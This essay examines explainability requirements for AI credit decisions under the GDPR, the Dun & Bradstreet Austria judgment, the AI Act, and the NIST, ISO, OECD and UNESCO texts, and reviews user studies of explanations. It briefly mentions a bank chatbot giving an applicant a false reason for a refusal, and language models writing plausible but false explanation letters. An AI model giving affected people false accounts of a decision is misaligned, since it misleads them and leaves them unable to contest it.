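The refused applicant has a firmer right under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

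For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" is in recital 71, not in the articles. In 2018, the AI4People committee, which included Floridi, recommended that people should have such a right.

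The word "solely" also limits the right. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Unless the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply. A bank could therefore avoid a duty to explain by having a loan officer review the system's recommendations, even though the applicant has just as much reason to want an explanation.

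The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about Schufa. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. A lender that buys scores can no longer avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal. The ruling helps less when a bank runs its own model and its officers actually consider each case.

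In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case from Vienna, the Court of Justice then settled what people can ask for. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman the Court calls CK, because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. After she complained, the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that its trade secrets meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

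The company that scored CK had told her the score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". That explains very little, because even if her age and address each counted for half of the score, she still wouldn't know whether her address had earned 10 or 90 points out of 100. The information also seemed to be false. The score suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite conclusion.

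An Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the court hearing this second case appointed an expert. The expert said the company must disclose at least the data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

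The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The expert group had given the same justification in 2019 for explaining decisions. The Court relied partly on recital 71, which isn't legally binding.

The judges also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful and the Romanian word means relevant, while the German and English words can refer to both the value of the information and how intelligible it is. The judges concluded that these meanings complement one another, so the information has to be both relevant to the applicant and easy for her to understand.

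According to the judgment, a company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail is not enough. An applicant who received the formula with 300 engineered variables would have a complete and accurate account of her score but still wouldn't know what to say in an appeal. The company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not giving an explanation.

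The right is therefore to explainability, not interpretability, so the first bank does not fulfil it just by having a readable model. Its formula is simple enough that a court might accept it with little added, but it would be safer to send the applicant the full calculation, showing her three figures and the 15 points she lost for the missed payment. The second bank also owes her an explanation, though it can't send her a calculation like this.

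The Court suggested an explanation that the bank could give. A national court might find it sufficient to tell a person how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result". This is a counterfactual explanation, like the two that the second bank's clerk produced without access to the model's workings. The suggestion is practical, but it fits awkwardly with the demand for the procedure and principles actually applied, because the clerk knows what would have changed the refusal but not what procedure the model used to arrive at the score. The Court also did not say which changes a company has to report, so the bank could still leave out the changes that the applicant could make.

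The phrase "actually applied" rules out explanations that are plausible but false. If the Austrian court confirmed that there were two conflicting assessments, Dun & Bradstreet would have to give CK the one it had made for the phone operator and explain why the results differed. The bank whose chatbot gave a false reason for refusing an overdraft would fail the same test, but the applicant would first have to suspect that the reason was false. The Court did not give CK the list of other people's scores that the expert had recommended for checking Dun & Bradstreet's explanation.

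When a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule. The first bank could therefore keep its formula secret from competitors, but it could not refuse an explanation merely because the formula was a trade secret.

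Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If a model refuses a loan by itself, the applicant would normally use the GDPR. If a loan officer makes a real decision with the model's help, Article 86 should apply instead, once it takes effect. Unlike the GDPR, it includes no right to contest the decision or have a person review it. The GDPR may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that proposed GDPR amendments from the same legislative package as the AI Omnibus were still under negotiation.

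### Standards bodies that define the same words differently

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of the system's purpose. NIST adds that transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what that means to the user.

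Article 13 uses "interpret" much as NIST does. A loan officer who knows that 0.794 is a high risk value, and what the bank should do about it, understands what the output means for its purpose. Rogha uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as NIST does, but what Rudin and Lipton call interpretability is closer to NIST's explainability.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability in their 2022 AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, as the property of a system "to express important factors" influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. According to a note in the standard, explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?", without arguing that the result was the best one. NIST uses the term "interpretability" for answering that question.

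The second bank's refusal letter shows how these definitions could cause confusion. It describes what would have changed the decision but not the mechanism behind it, so under NIST's definitions it contributes to interpretability. Under the ISO/IEC definition it contributes to explainability because it names important factors, although a strict reader could object that the clerk, not the system, expressed them. If the bank's contract with its supplier promised an "explainable" model, the two companies could disagree about whether the supplier had kept the promise, and each could cite a standard in its favor.

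ISO and IEC have not always used the terms consistently either. Their 2020 technical report on testing AI systems defined explainability as the level of understanding of how a system came up with a given result, and interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. The second definition ties interpretability to mechanisms, which is almost the opposite of what NIST means by it. A company selling in both markets would do well to spell out what it is promising instead of relying on either word.

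The vocabulary standard also does not specify which people have to understand the factors. NIST recommends that descriptions of how a system works suit the user's role, knowledge and skill. An explanation that only the supplier's engineers could follow might satisfy the ISO/IEC definition, but it would not meet NIST's advice if the user were a loan officer.

### The OECD and UNESCO principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted principles for AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. One of them, "transparency and explainability", asks those who develop or operate AI to give people affected by an output easy-to-understand information about the data, factors, processes or logic that led to it.

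The 2019 version limited plain information about the factors and logic to people who were adversely affected and wanted to challenge an outcome. The revision extends it to everyone affected and adds the sources of the data, but only "where feasible and useful". For a black box, that phrase could have the same effect as the expert group's "to the extent possible". The revision also says that adversely affected people should receive information that enables them to challenge the output, and it doesn't apply the phrase to this requirement. The second bank could perhaps argue that it can't feasibly describe its model's logic, but it would still have to give the refused applicant enough information to appeal.

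UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific organisation, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Recommendation defines explainability as "making intelligible and providing insight into the outcome of AI systems". The definition also covers how each algorithmic building block works and contributes to the outcome, which includes most of what others call interpretability. No one can explain a large neural network in this way if the building blocks are its neurons. If they are larger components, such as the model, the cut-off and the database of missed payments, the second bank could describe how each contributes to a refusal.

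UNESCO's member states also agreed that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision. This covers nearly everything Floridi's group called explicability, though UNESCO does not use that word. The applicant whom the bank confused with a namesake lacked only such a staff member. UNESCO's recommendation is not legally binding on the bank, but the GDPR gives her a comparable right that she can enforce in court if the decision was fully automated.

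In the table below, the GDPR and the AI Act are law, although Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not yet apply. The other texts are voluntary. Article 14 is the only legal provision in the table written for the person who works with a system's outputs, such as the loan officer, but it gives her no right she could enforce against the supplier or her employer.

| Text | Word used | What is required | From whom | For whom | Is the recipient expected to manage without a specialist? |
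|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The person it affects | Yes, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible to her |
| AI Act, Article 13 | "Interpret" | A sufficiently transparent design, with instructions | Provider | Deployer | Not necessarily, since a deployer can employ specialists |
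| AI Act, Article 14 | "Correctly interpret" | A system that people can understand well enough to oversee and overrule | Provider | The people who oversee the system | Probably, with training and support from the deployer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "Clear and meaningful explanations" | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | The person affected | Yes, by implication |
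| NIST framework | Explainability and interpretability | An account of mechanisms, and the meaning of an output for its purpose | Organisations that choose to follow the framework | Operators, overseers and users | Yes, if descriptions suit each user's role and skill |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Explainability | A system that expresses the important factors behind its results | Nobody, since it only defines the term | "Humans" | Not specified |
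| OECD principles | Transparency and explainability | Plain information about an output where feasible and useful, and enough information to challenge it | Those who develop or operate AI | People affected | Yes |
| UNESCO recommendation | Explainability | Reasons for decisions that affect rights, and a member of staff who can correct them | Companies and public bodies that use AI | People affected | Yes, by implication |

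## Should users be able to explain a system without specialist help?

Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to enable a loan officer to interpret a model's output correctly, but she may still need to call a specialist to do it. People who think users should be able to explain a system themselves may want the officer to follow an explanation that a specialist has prepared, to obtain one when no specialist is available, or to formulate one in lending terms and apply it to the next applicant. A bank can meet one of these demands without meeting the others.

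### Following, obtaining and formulating an explanation

The second bank's model gave the refused applicant 4 of the 20 points she needed. Suppose a specialist tests the model and writes the officer a note explaining how the applicant's debts and missed payment combined to produce that score. The officer understands the note if she can tell from it what the applicant might do next. The bank doesn't have to change the model for this, but it does need a specialist who writes clearly and has the time.

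Suppose the officer has software that lets her change an entry and run the model again. She deletes the missed payment, sees the output rise to 24, and has an explanation without a specialist's help. But she might not understand every explanation she can obtain by herself. If the software showed her Shapley values instead, she would get them just as quickly, but she might misread them and wrongly tell the applicant that paying off the debts would not be enough.

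The officer formulates an explanation if she works out that the model approves applicants with either debts like these or a missed payment, but not both, and adds that a borrower with both probably has nothing to fall back on. She should then be able to predict, before running the model, that it will approve the next applicant, who has similar debts, a slightly higher income and a clean record. Her remark about having nothing to fall back on is a lender's reason for the pattern, and a correct prediction doesn't show that it is the right one.

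### Where the demand to formulate comes from

In 1983 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" for programs that learn from data. Michalski wanted their results to resemble the descriptions a human expert might produce from the same data, with each part simple enough to grasp at once and put into ordinary language. A program trained on loan records might produce "people with heavy debts who have missed a payment rarely repay", which a loan officer could have written. Requiring this resemblance is a weakness of the postulate, because a program may be most useful when it finds something no expert would have written.

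Donald Michie, another early researcher, cared more about what people could do with the result. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) traces this concern to his 1982 idea of a "human window", the range of descriptions that a brain with limited memory and speed can take in. On this view, a system may use any internal representation if it can communicate its "how" and "why" within the window. Research from 1982 used chess endgames to examine machine advice that fell outside the window, and also discussed real disasters such as the reactor accident at Three Mile Island.

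In 1988 Michie set out three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong one if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it teaches people what it has learned so well that they outperform people who have studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes from this that developers have to test whether people can use a result, because calling it interpretable doesn't make it comprehensible.

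Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the test as a subtraction:

benefit of the explanation = average performance with it − average performance without it

One group of loan officers might study 50 old files, while another studies the machine's explanation of what it learned from them. Both groups then put the material away and assess 100 new applicants. If the first group gets 60 right on average and the second gets 70, the explanation's benefit is 10 percentage points, provided the difference is too large to be chance. The effect can also be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found this with explanations that were too complex.

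An officer could pass this test without being able to state the rule. Putting the material away also makes the test stricter than her job, where she can keep the rule on a card. Michie wanted people to get better at the task, which is not always the same as getting better at predicting the model. Doctors who had memorised the asthma rule would have predicted the pneumonia model's outputs more accurately but treated their patients worse.

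Doran and colleagues drew on Michie for their idea of comprehensible systems. Such a system can be a black box, but it accompanies its answer with symbols, usually words or pictures, from which users build their own explanation. For instance, it might label a photograph "factory" and list the objects it detected, leaving the user to recognize that such objects are often found in factories.

Doran and colleagues also warned that people with different background knowledge may build different explanations from the same symbols. If the second bank's model printed "debts, missed payment, moved house" beside a refusal, one officer might conclude that the applicant was overstretched and another that she would be hard to trace. They therefore thought that a truly explainable system should do the reasoning itself, using a store of knowledge about the field, and give the user a finished explanation.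 Their position only partly supports the view that users should formulate explanations.

Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) set the strictest requirement in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*. They call a model explainable only if developers present it entirely in the terms of the field where it is used, and an expert in that field understands it and knows how to apply it to new cases. An explanation that relies on weights, distances or hidden layers, which are foreign to medicine and lending, is a "quasi-explanation". It may satisfy a machine learning specialist, but a doctor would still call the model a black box.

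A model can be explainable even if the expert doesn't believe it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a model "explained" only if the expert accepts it both because it is accurate and because it fits what she knows from outside the dataset. By their definitions, the asthma rule made the pneumonia model at least partly explainable, but no doctor would have called the model explained.

### The argument from responsibility

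Doran and colleagues open their paper by asking whether readers would blindly trust a machine's decision if they were held accountable for it. Spelled out, the argument behind that question has three premises:

- Whoever acts on an output answers for it.
- Answering for an output requires judging the reasons for it.
- If only a specialist can supply the reasons, the person acting on the output can't judge them when she makes the decision.

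The loan officer must therefore be able to find the reasons without a specialist. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on any theory of explanation, but each premise holds only under certain conditions.

An officer who signs a refusal seems to answer for it. But if her manager counts every departure from the model against her, she has little real choice, and it would be fairer to blame the bank. The bank could also avoid giving her the reasons by announcing that management answers for the model and that she only enters the data. That would be consistent with the argument, but nobody would be overseeing individual decisions, which is her role under Article 14.

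One objection to the premise about judging reasons is that professionals properly rely on other experts. Before approving a mortgage, the officer gets a surveyor to value the house. She can't redo the valuation, and nobody expects her to. She is responsible for choosing a qualified surveyor, noticing if he has visited the wrong house, and questioning a figure that looks absurd. She has reasons to rely on him, though she hasn't judged all his reasons for the figure. Similarly, a bank that has tested its model well might ask her only to know when the model is reliable, much as London would ask of doctors.

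The analogy holds only in part, because the surveyor answers only part of her question. Once she knows what the house is worth, she still has to decide whether to lend. If the model tells her whether to lend, and she relies on it as she relies on the surveyor, she has nothing left to decide. She can also ask the surveyor why he deducted 20,000 euros, and he will mention the damp in the cellar, which she understands without being a surveyor. The objection is therefore stronger for models that supply one ingredient of a decision, such as an estimate of the applicant's future income, than for models that supply the decision itself.

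The premise about timing depends on how quickly someone has to decide and how easily she can reach a specialist. A mortgage application takes weeks, so a specialist would have time to look at a strange result, but an overdraft decision may take ten minutes. If the bank decides 400 overdrafts a day and a specialist needs 15 minutes to explain each one, the explanations take 100 hours, a full day's work for about a dozen specialists. If the bank's officers refer only the one case in twenty that looks odd, the explanations take five hours, but the officers must be able to recognise an odd case by themselves.

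Specialists can also help before the decision, so that officers don't need them when an applicant is present. The specialist at the second bank could teach the officers in an afternoon how debts and missed payments interact, and they could use that knowledge for months, until someone retrains the model. Simkute (2024), *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis based partly on a study of scientists and AI developers, argues for something similar. Professionals often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to the task, and Simkute recommends training at the start and continuing collaboration with developers as a foundation for introducing explanations at all.

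With these conditions, the argument supports requiring that the officer be able to obtain and follow the reasons in time to judge them. It doesn't show that she must be able to formulate them herself, which would require a further duty, such as explaining the refusal to the applicant or justifying an exception to her manager. She would have such a duty under Müller's goal that people should be able to explain the decisions they base on AI, but a bank could instead assign it to whoever writes the refusal letters.

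### Which abilities the officer needs

Much of the disagreement about whether users "understand" a system comes from treating understanding as one thing. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) divide it into six groups of abilities, which researchers can test separately. They criticize calls for "sufficient understanding", as in the draft of Article 14, for not specifying who has to understand what and why. The table applies their six groups to the second bank's loan officer. The last column is a judgment about her job and does not come from their paper.

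| Ability | What it means for the loan officer | Does she need it to decide a case? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | She knows that the 4 on her screen is a score and that the cut-off is 20 | Yes |
| Assessing | She notices that the model is counting a debt the applicant has already repaid, or that a score is unreasonable | Yes |
| Predicting | She expects an approval for someone with similar debts and a clean record | Usually, because a surprising output is a reason to look closer |
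| Intervening | She can find a change that would bring an applicant to 20 points | Only if she advises applicants |
| Explaining | She can say what led to an output | Only if she has to justify it to someone |
| Designing | She could specify the model's parts and how they should work together | No |

Even the supplier's engineers may lack the ability to design a system in this sense. Speith and colleagues say that training a deep neural network doesn't count as design, because a designer has to specify how the system works.

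They present the abilities as a pyramid, with the more demanding ones higher up, but someone can have a higher one without those below it. For example, a person who doesn't know the field may explain an output but be unable to assess whether it was appropriate. Simkute reports such a gap opening between new professionals, who know a lot about AI but less about their field, and older ones, who know their field better than they know AI. A recent graduate at the bank might explain accurately how the model arrived at 4 points but not realise that lenders have good reason to ignore a payment missed during a postal strike.

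This is a reason not to make formulation the general test. A bank that hired officers for their ability to explain the model could end up with people who are worse at noticing its mistakes. Speith and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for whichever ability serves the purpose, rather than always the most demanding one.

Their approach doesn't determine who should have which ability. They describe a hiring manager who is accountable for assessing applicants with the help of an AI ranking. To follow the ranking, he only has to recognise that an applicant named April is in tenth place. To be accountable for how he uses it, he might need to understand how the system turns information about applicants into a rank. Testing his abilities can't show whether he should be accountable, because that depends on his job and on what is fair to him.

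### When the field has no word for a pattern

Kovalerchuk's rule makes explanations less faithful if a model relies on patterns that the field has no words for, because developers must then leave those patterns out or replace them with the nearest familiar idea.

Even the first bank's formula has this problem, if one takes the rule literally. Kovalerchuk and colleagues deny that weighted sums are generally interpretable, because adding unlike quantities, such as blood pressure and temperature, has no meaning in medicine. A sum of income and debt ratio is no better. They propose turning such a formula into a set of logical rules, each covering a small range of cases. For applicants with one missed payment, the formula approves a loan if

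income ≥ 30 + 80 × debt ratio

with income in thousands of euros. The bank could divide the debt ratio into steps of 0.1 and give each step a single threshold. One of the rules would then be that an applicant with one missed payment and a debt ratio between 0.4 and 0.5 needs an income of 70,000 euros.

An officer can use that rule without knowing what a weight is, but it sometimes gives a different result from the formula. An applicant with an income of 65,000 euros and a debt ratio of 0.42 scores 20 + 32.5 − 16.8 − 15 = 20.7, so she would qualify for the loan under the formula but not under the rule. With debt-ratio steps of 0.01, the income threshold is at most 800 euros too high, rather than 8,000, but the bank needs ten times as many rules. Kovalerchuk and colleagues accept that the set of rules can be large and suggest that software generate only the one that applies to each case.

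The bank would probably do better to keep the formula. Lenders have awarded and deducted points for decades, so a sum of points is familiar to them. Fields also adopt new terms. Doctors now use the body mass index every day, though it combines unlike quantities by dividing weight by the square of height. Kovalerchuk and colleagues allow for this by saying that the terms they exclude have no meaning in the field "yet". Their rule is reasonable as a warning against giving officers unfamiliar terms without explanation, but not as a permanent ban on new terms.

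Explanations in words can also be too coarse. Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest making a very large decision tree easier to grasp by replacing exact limits with words such as "large" and "small". Its rule for one class might then become "large, light objects", or even "objects like buckets". This gives people a good idea of the whole tree, but it would not help an applicant whose debt ratio is just over a limit, because she needs to know the exact limit.

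Another approach is to build the field's vocabulary into the system. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* mentions a 1995 proposal by Van de Merckt and Decaestecker for systems with two layers, one optimised for the task and the other for describing the first layer's output in an understandable way. The description can still misrepresent how the first layer reached its decision, because that layer doesn't use the description.

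Baskar and colleagues describe a tool for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays that avoids this by basing its decision on the named features. Neural networks first estimate how likely the image is to show features that radiologists have names for, such as an enlarged heart or air-space opacification (cloudy areas where there should be air). A decision tree then uses these estimates to reach a result, and the tool prints the path through the tree as its reasons. Its predictions were about as good as those of a single neural network that went straight from image to diagnosis.

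The tool classified one X-ray as "not Covid", partly because opacification was improbable. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out an opacification in the upper right lobe that was consistent with Covid. Baskar and colleagues treat such a refutation as a sign that the person found the explanation intelligible. That is too generous in general, since people can reject an explanation just because they dislike the answer. But this radiologist identified the missing finding without help from an AI specialist. The hospital would still need a specialist to find out why the neural network had overlooked it.

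In lending, the loan officer is better placed to judge whether a reason is a good one, and the applicant to judge whether the facts are right. This difference underlies the dispute between Robbins and Cheon. "Debt ratio" may be unfamiliar to the applicant, so an explanation that satisfies Kovalerchuk's rule for lenders can fail for their customers.

Doran and colleagues compare this to a doctor who tells a patient the main findings behind a diagnosis but explains the technical steps to colleagues. The applicant doesn't decide other people's applications, so there is no point in requiring her to apply the explanation to new cases. But she needs to be able to get and understand it without hiring a specialist, because most people refused an overdraft can't afford one.

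### Language models as translators

Language models seem able to provide what Doran and colleagues wanted, a finished explanation in the terms of the field. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose this use in *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding* and call it "Explanatory AI". Their example is a system that recommends changing a drug's dose and supports this with Shapley values of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. A nurse or doctor wants to know why the change makes clinical sense. A language model could connect the numbers to medical knowledge, adapt the explanation to the reader and answer questions about it at any hour.

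Meske and colleagues based their proposal partly on observing and interviewing six nursing staff in German home care and on interviewing six AI experts. These studies give some evidence of what users want, but they can't show whether a language model's explanations are correct. "Where appropriate", Meske and colleagues also put an explanation's plausibility in context ahead of how strictly it matches the algorithm. In their lending example, a loan officer might use the importance of each input to satisfy regulators, and Explanatory AI to explain decisions to applicants.

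This division would give the regulator the faithful account and the applicant the plausible one, although she must act on the explanation. A language model given only the second bank's Shapley values could easily write to her, "Your debts cost you 11 points, so paying them off would not have been enough." That sentence is clear and uses only a lender's terms, but it is false. In cases covered by the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, it would also fail to explain the procedure and principles actually applied.

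The language model that turns the contributions into a letter is a second black box. Wrong letters read as well as correct ones, and the officer can't tell from reading a wrong letter whether the fault lies in the loan model, the method that calculated the contributions or the language model. Suppose the calculation gives a fair picture in 95 per cent of cases and the language model reports it correctly in 95 per cent. If the errors are independent, only about 90 per cent of letters are right on both counts.

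Ai and colleagues built a system that shows how much expert work can still be needed to explain something to users. It taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would rule out about half the possible locations. A program first learned this strategy as a set of logical rules. Two language models specialised in code put the rules into plain English, another model combined their versions into one explanation, and a panel of models scored the results.

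Experts then checked the top quarter of the explanations by hand and selected from them. For one task, they found that other high-scoring explanations made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure. The selected explanations still did not help people more than learning unaided. The language models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the experts could compare each explanation with the readable rules it was supposed to translate, which the second bank cannot do because it has no readable original.

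A lender can still check some sentences in a letter explaining a refusal by running the loan model again. Software could first test which changes to the application would have reversed the refusal. A language model could then write the letter from those findings and be barred from adding others. The loan officer could repeat the tests in a minute. The letter would have to leave out sentences such as "borrowers with both problems have nothing to fall back on", which rerunning the loan model can't confirm. If the language model includes one anyway, the officer has to judge it from what she knows about lending.

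## What people can do with explanations: the evidence

Researchers can run experiments to test whether a loan officer can follow an explanation, predict the next decision from it or notice that it is wrong. They seldom do, and the results so far are less encouraging than people usually assume when they argue for explainability.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked for three months with a professional librarian to refine a search of Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. Leaving out reviews and workshop papers, they found 18,254 papers in English whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and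 16 of those were off topic. Three people scored each of the remaining 237 papers. Of these, 128 had tested their method on people, or 54 per cent of the 237 and 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

The other 109 papers used the vocabulary of human testing but did no such testing. Some compared a program's output with labels people had written earlier. Others argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test.

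The figure of 0.7 per cent is probably too low. The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so a paper whose abstract described "a user study with 40 participants" would not have been among the 253. The 18,254 papers also presumably include some that only applied an existing explanation method to crop yields or engine faults and claimed nothing about readers. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 per cent. A smaller survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, found that one in five had tested with users. On either estimate, most explanation methods come with no evidence that they help people understand.

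The tests were often poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In many papers, students judged tools meant for pilots or doctors, and in some, only two or three experts did the judging. In many, participants answered little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or compared the new explanation with one that contained grammatical errors.

A yes to that question shows that people are satisfied, but not whether they trust the system enough to follow it, understand it well enough to predict it, or make better decisions with it. Rogha describes a demanding standard for decisions, complementary team performance, which a person and an AI system meet if they do better together than either would alone.

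### Predicting a readable model and correcting its mistakes

The case for readable models rests partly on the hope that people will notice when one goes wrong, as the doctor did with the asthma rule. Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 non-specialists recruited online. The participants estimated apartment prices in New York City with the help of a model.

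The model was a weighted sum, like the first bank's formula. Some participants saw a version with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw one with eight. Half of the people shown each version could see the weights and half saw only the predictions, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so that any difference in behaviour between the first four groups would come from what people saw of the model.

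The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practising on ten apartments, those with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments, in dollars:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in their own estimate |
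|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | 132,000 | 155,000 | 233,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | 206,000 | 144,000 | 232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | 261,000 | 164,000 | 248,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | 239,000 | 151,000 | 234,000 |
| No model | – | – | 331,000 |

Seeing the weights made the model with fewer inputs much easier to predict. When the model had eight inputs, people who saw the weights were worse at predicting its output than people who had only watched it make predictions. Lipton's warning that a weighted sum can become too long to follow seems to apply to models with far fewer than 300 variables.

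Being able to predict the short model did not make people follow it more closely, although doing so would have improved their estimates. People with a model made more accurate final estimates than people without one, but their estimates were less accurate than the model's own predictions. This falls short of the standard Rogha describes.

Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, and showed only some of them the model's weights. The twelfth apartment was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, more than $1 million in total, so its prediction was far too high. The researchers expected people who could see this weight to be better at spotting the mistake, but they corrected it less than people who could not see the weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and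 prices closer to the US median, had the same result.

The model also overpriced the eleventh apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model estimated its price most accurately, and people who could see the weights did worse than those who could not.

The most likely explanation is that the weights drew participants' attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, the harm disappeared when participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. The first bank could easily adopt both measures. Its loan officers could assess each applicant before seeing the score, and its software could flag unusual cases, such as someone who earns 1,000 euros a year.

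These participants received a flat $2.50 and had no professional experience with such cases. A loan officer who has read thousands of files might immediately notice an odd case, whether or not she could see the model's weights. Still, the experiments are evidence against assuming that publishing a formula is enough to get its mistakes corrected. The doctor who found the asthma rule was examining the model, while a loan officer is usually examining an applicant.

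### Readable models compared with black boxes

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group saw models that predicted whether Portuguese pupils would fail their final year. The real-estate group saw models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

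Each participant worked with one readable model, either a weighted sum or a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The black box came with or without SHAP explanations. For each model, participants predicted how it would classify one pupil or house and said which input mattered most to the model overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

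Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task. Participants rated the readable models as more confusing. Those who saw a tree often assumed that the input at the top or at the end of a branch was the most important, although the instructions gave the importance of each input.

Those instructions weaken the comparison. Everyone received the ranking of inputs, so nobody faced a black box without any explanation. The ranking also contained the answer to the question about the most important input. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants misread that question as being about the particular pupil or house. Failing to find a difference between two kinds of model also does not show that they are equally easy to understand.

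The study better supports the narrower claim that a tree or formula can distract domain users from a simpler account they already have. The participants spent only about ten minutes on the questions. Loan officers who used the same tree every day would presumably learn to read it, but that would need testing.

Bell and colleagues also add to the dispute over whether readable models are less accurate. In both fields, their best black box classified 89 per cent of cases correctly and their best readable model 88 per cent, much as Rudin would expect. But the gap would be wider if the county's tax assessors had time to inspect only a quarter of the houses and chose the ones a model ranked highest. With the best black box, 85 per cent of the selected houses would really be above the price limit, compared with 78 per cent for the best readable model. A bank comparing the two kinds of model therefore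 has to decide first which mistakes it cares about.

No participant worked with the most accurate model, so this result does not show that people can understand it as well as a readable one. The random forest they saw reached 78 per cent accuracy, the same as the decision tree.

### Specialists who misread their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how well data scientists use two common explanation tools. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they had met at work. They then planted similar problems in 1994 US census data, trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, and watched eleven other data scientists examine the results.

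Five of the eleven used SHAP. The other six used a tool for generalised additive models, which draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results. All of them received a short tutorial, and the researchers asked them directly about the inputs that contained the planted faults:

| Planted fault | Data scientists who found it |
|---|---|
| For a tenth of the high earners, the researchers had replaced the real age with 38 | 4 of 11 |
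| The same kind of employer appeared under three names, such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" | 1 of 11 |
| Two inputs recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours fell into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

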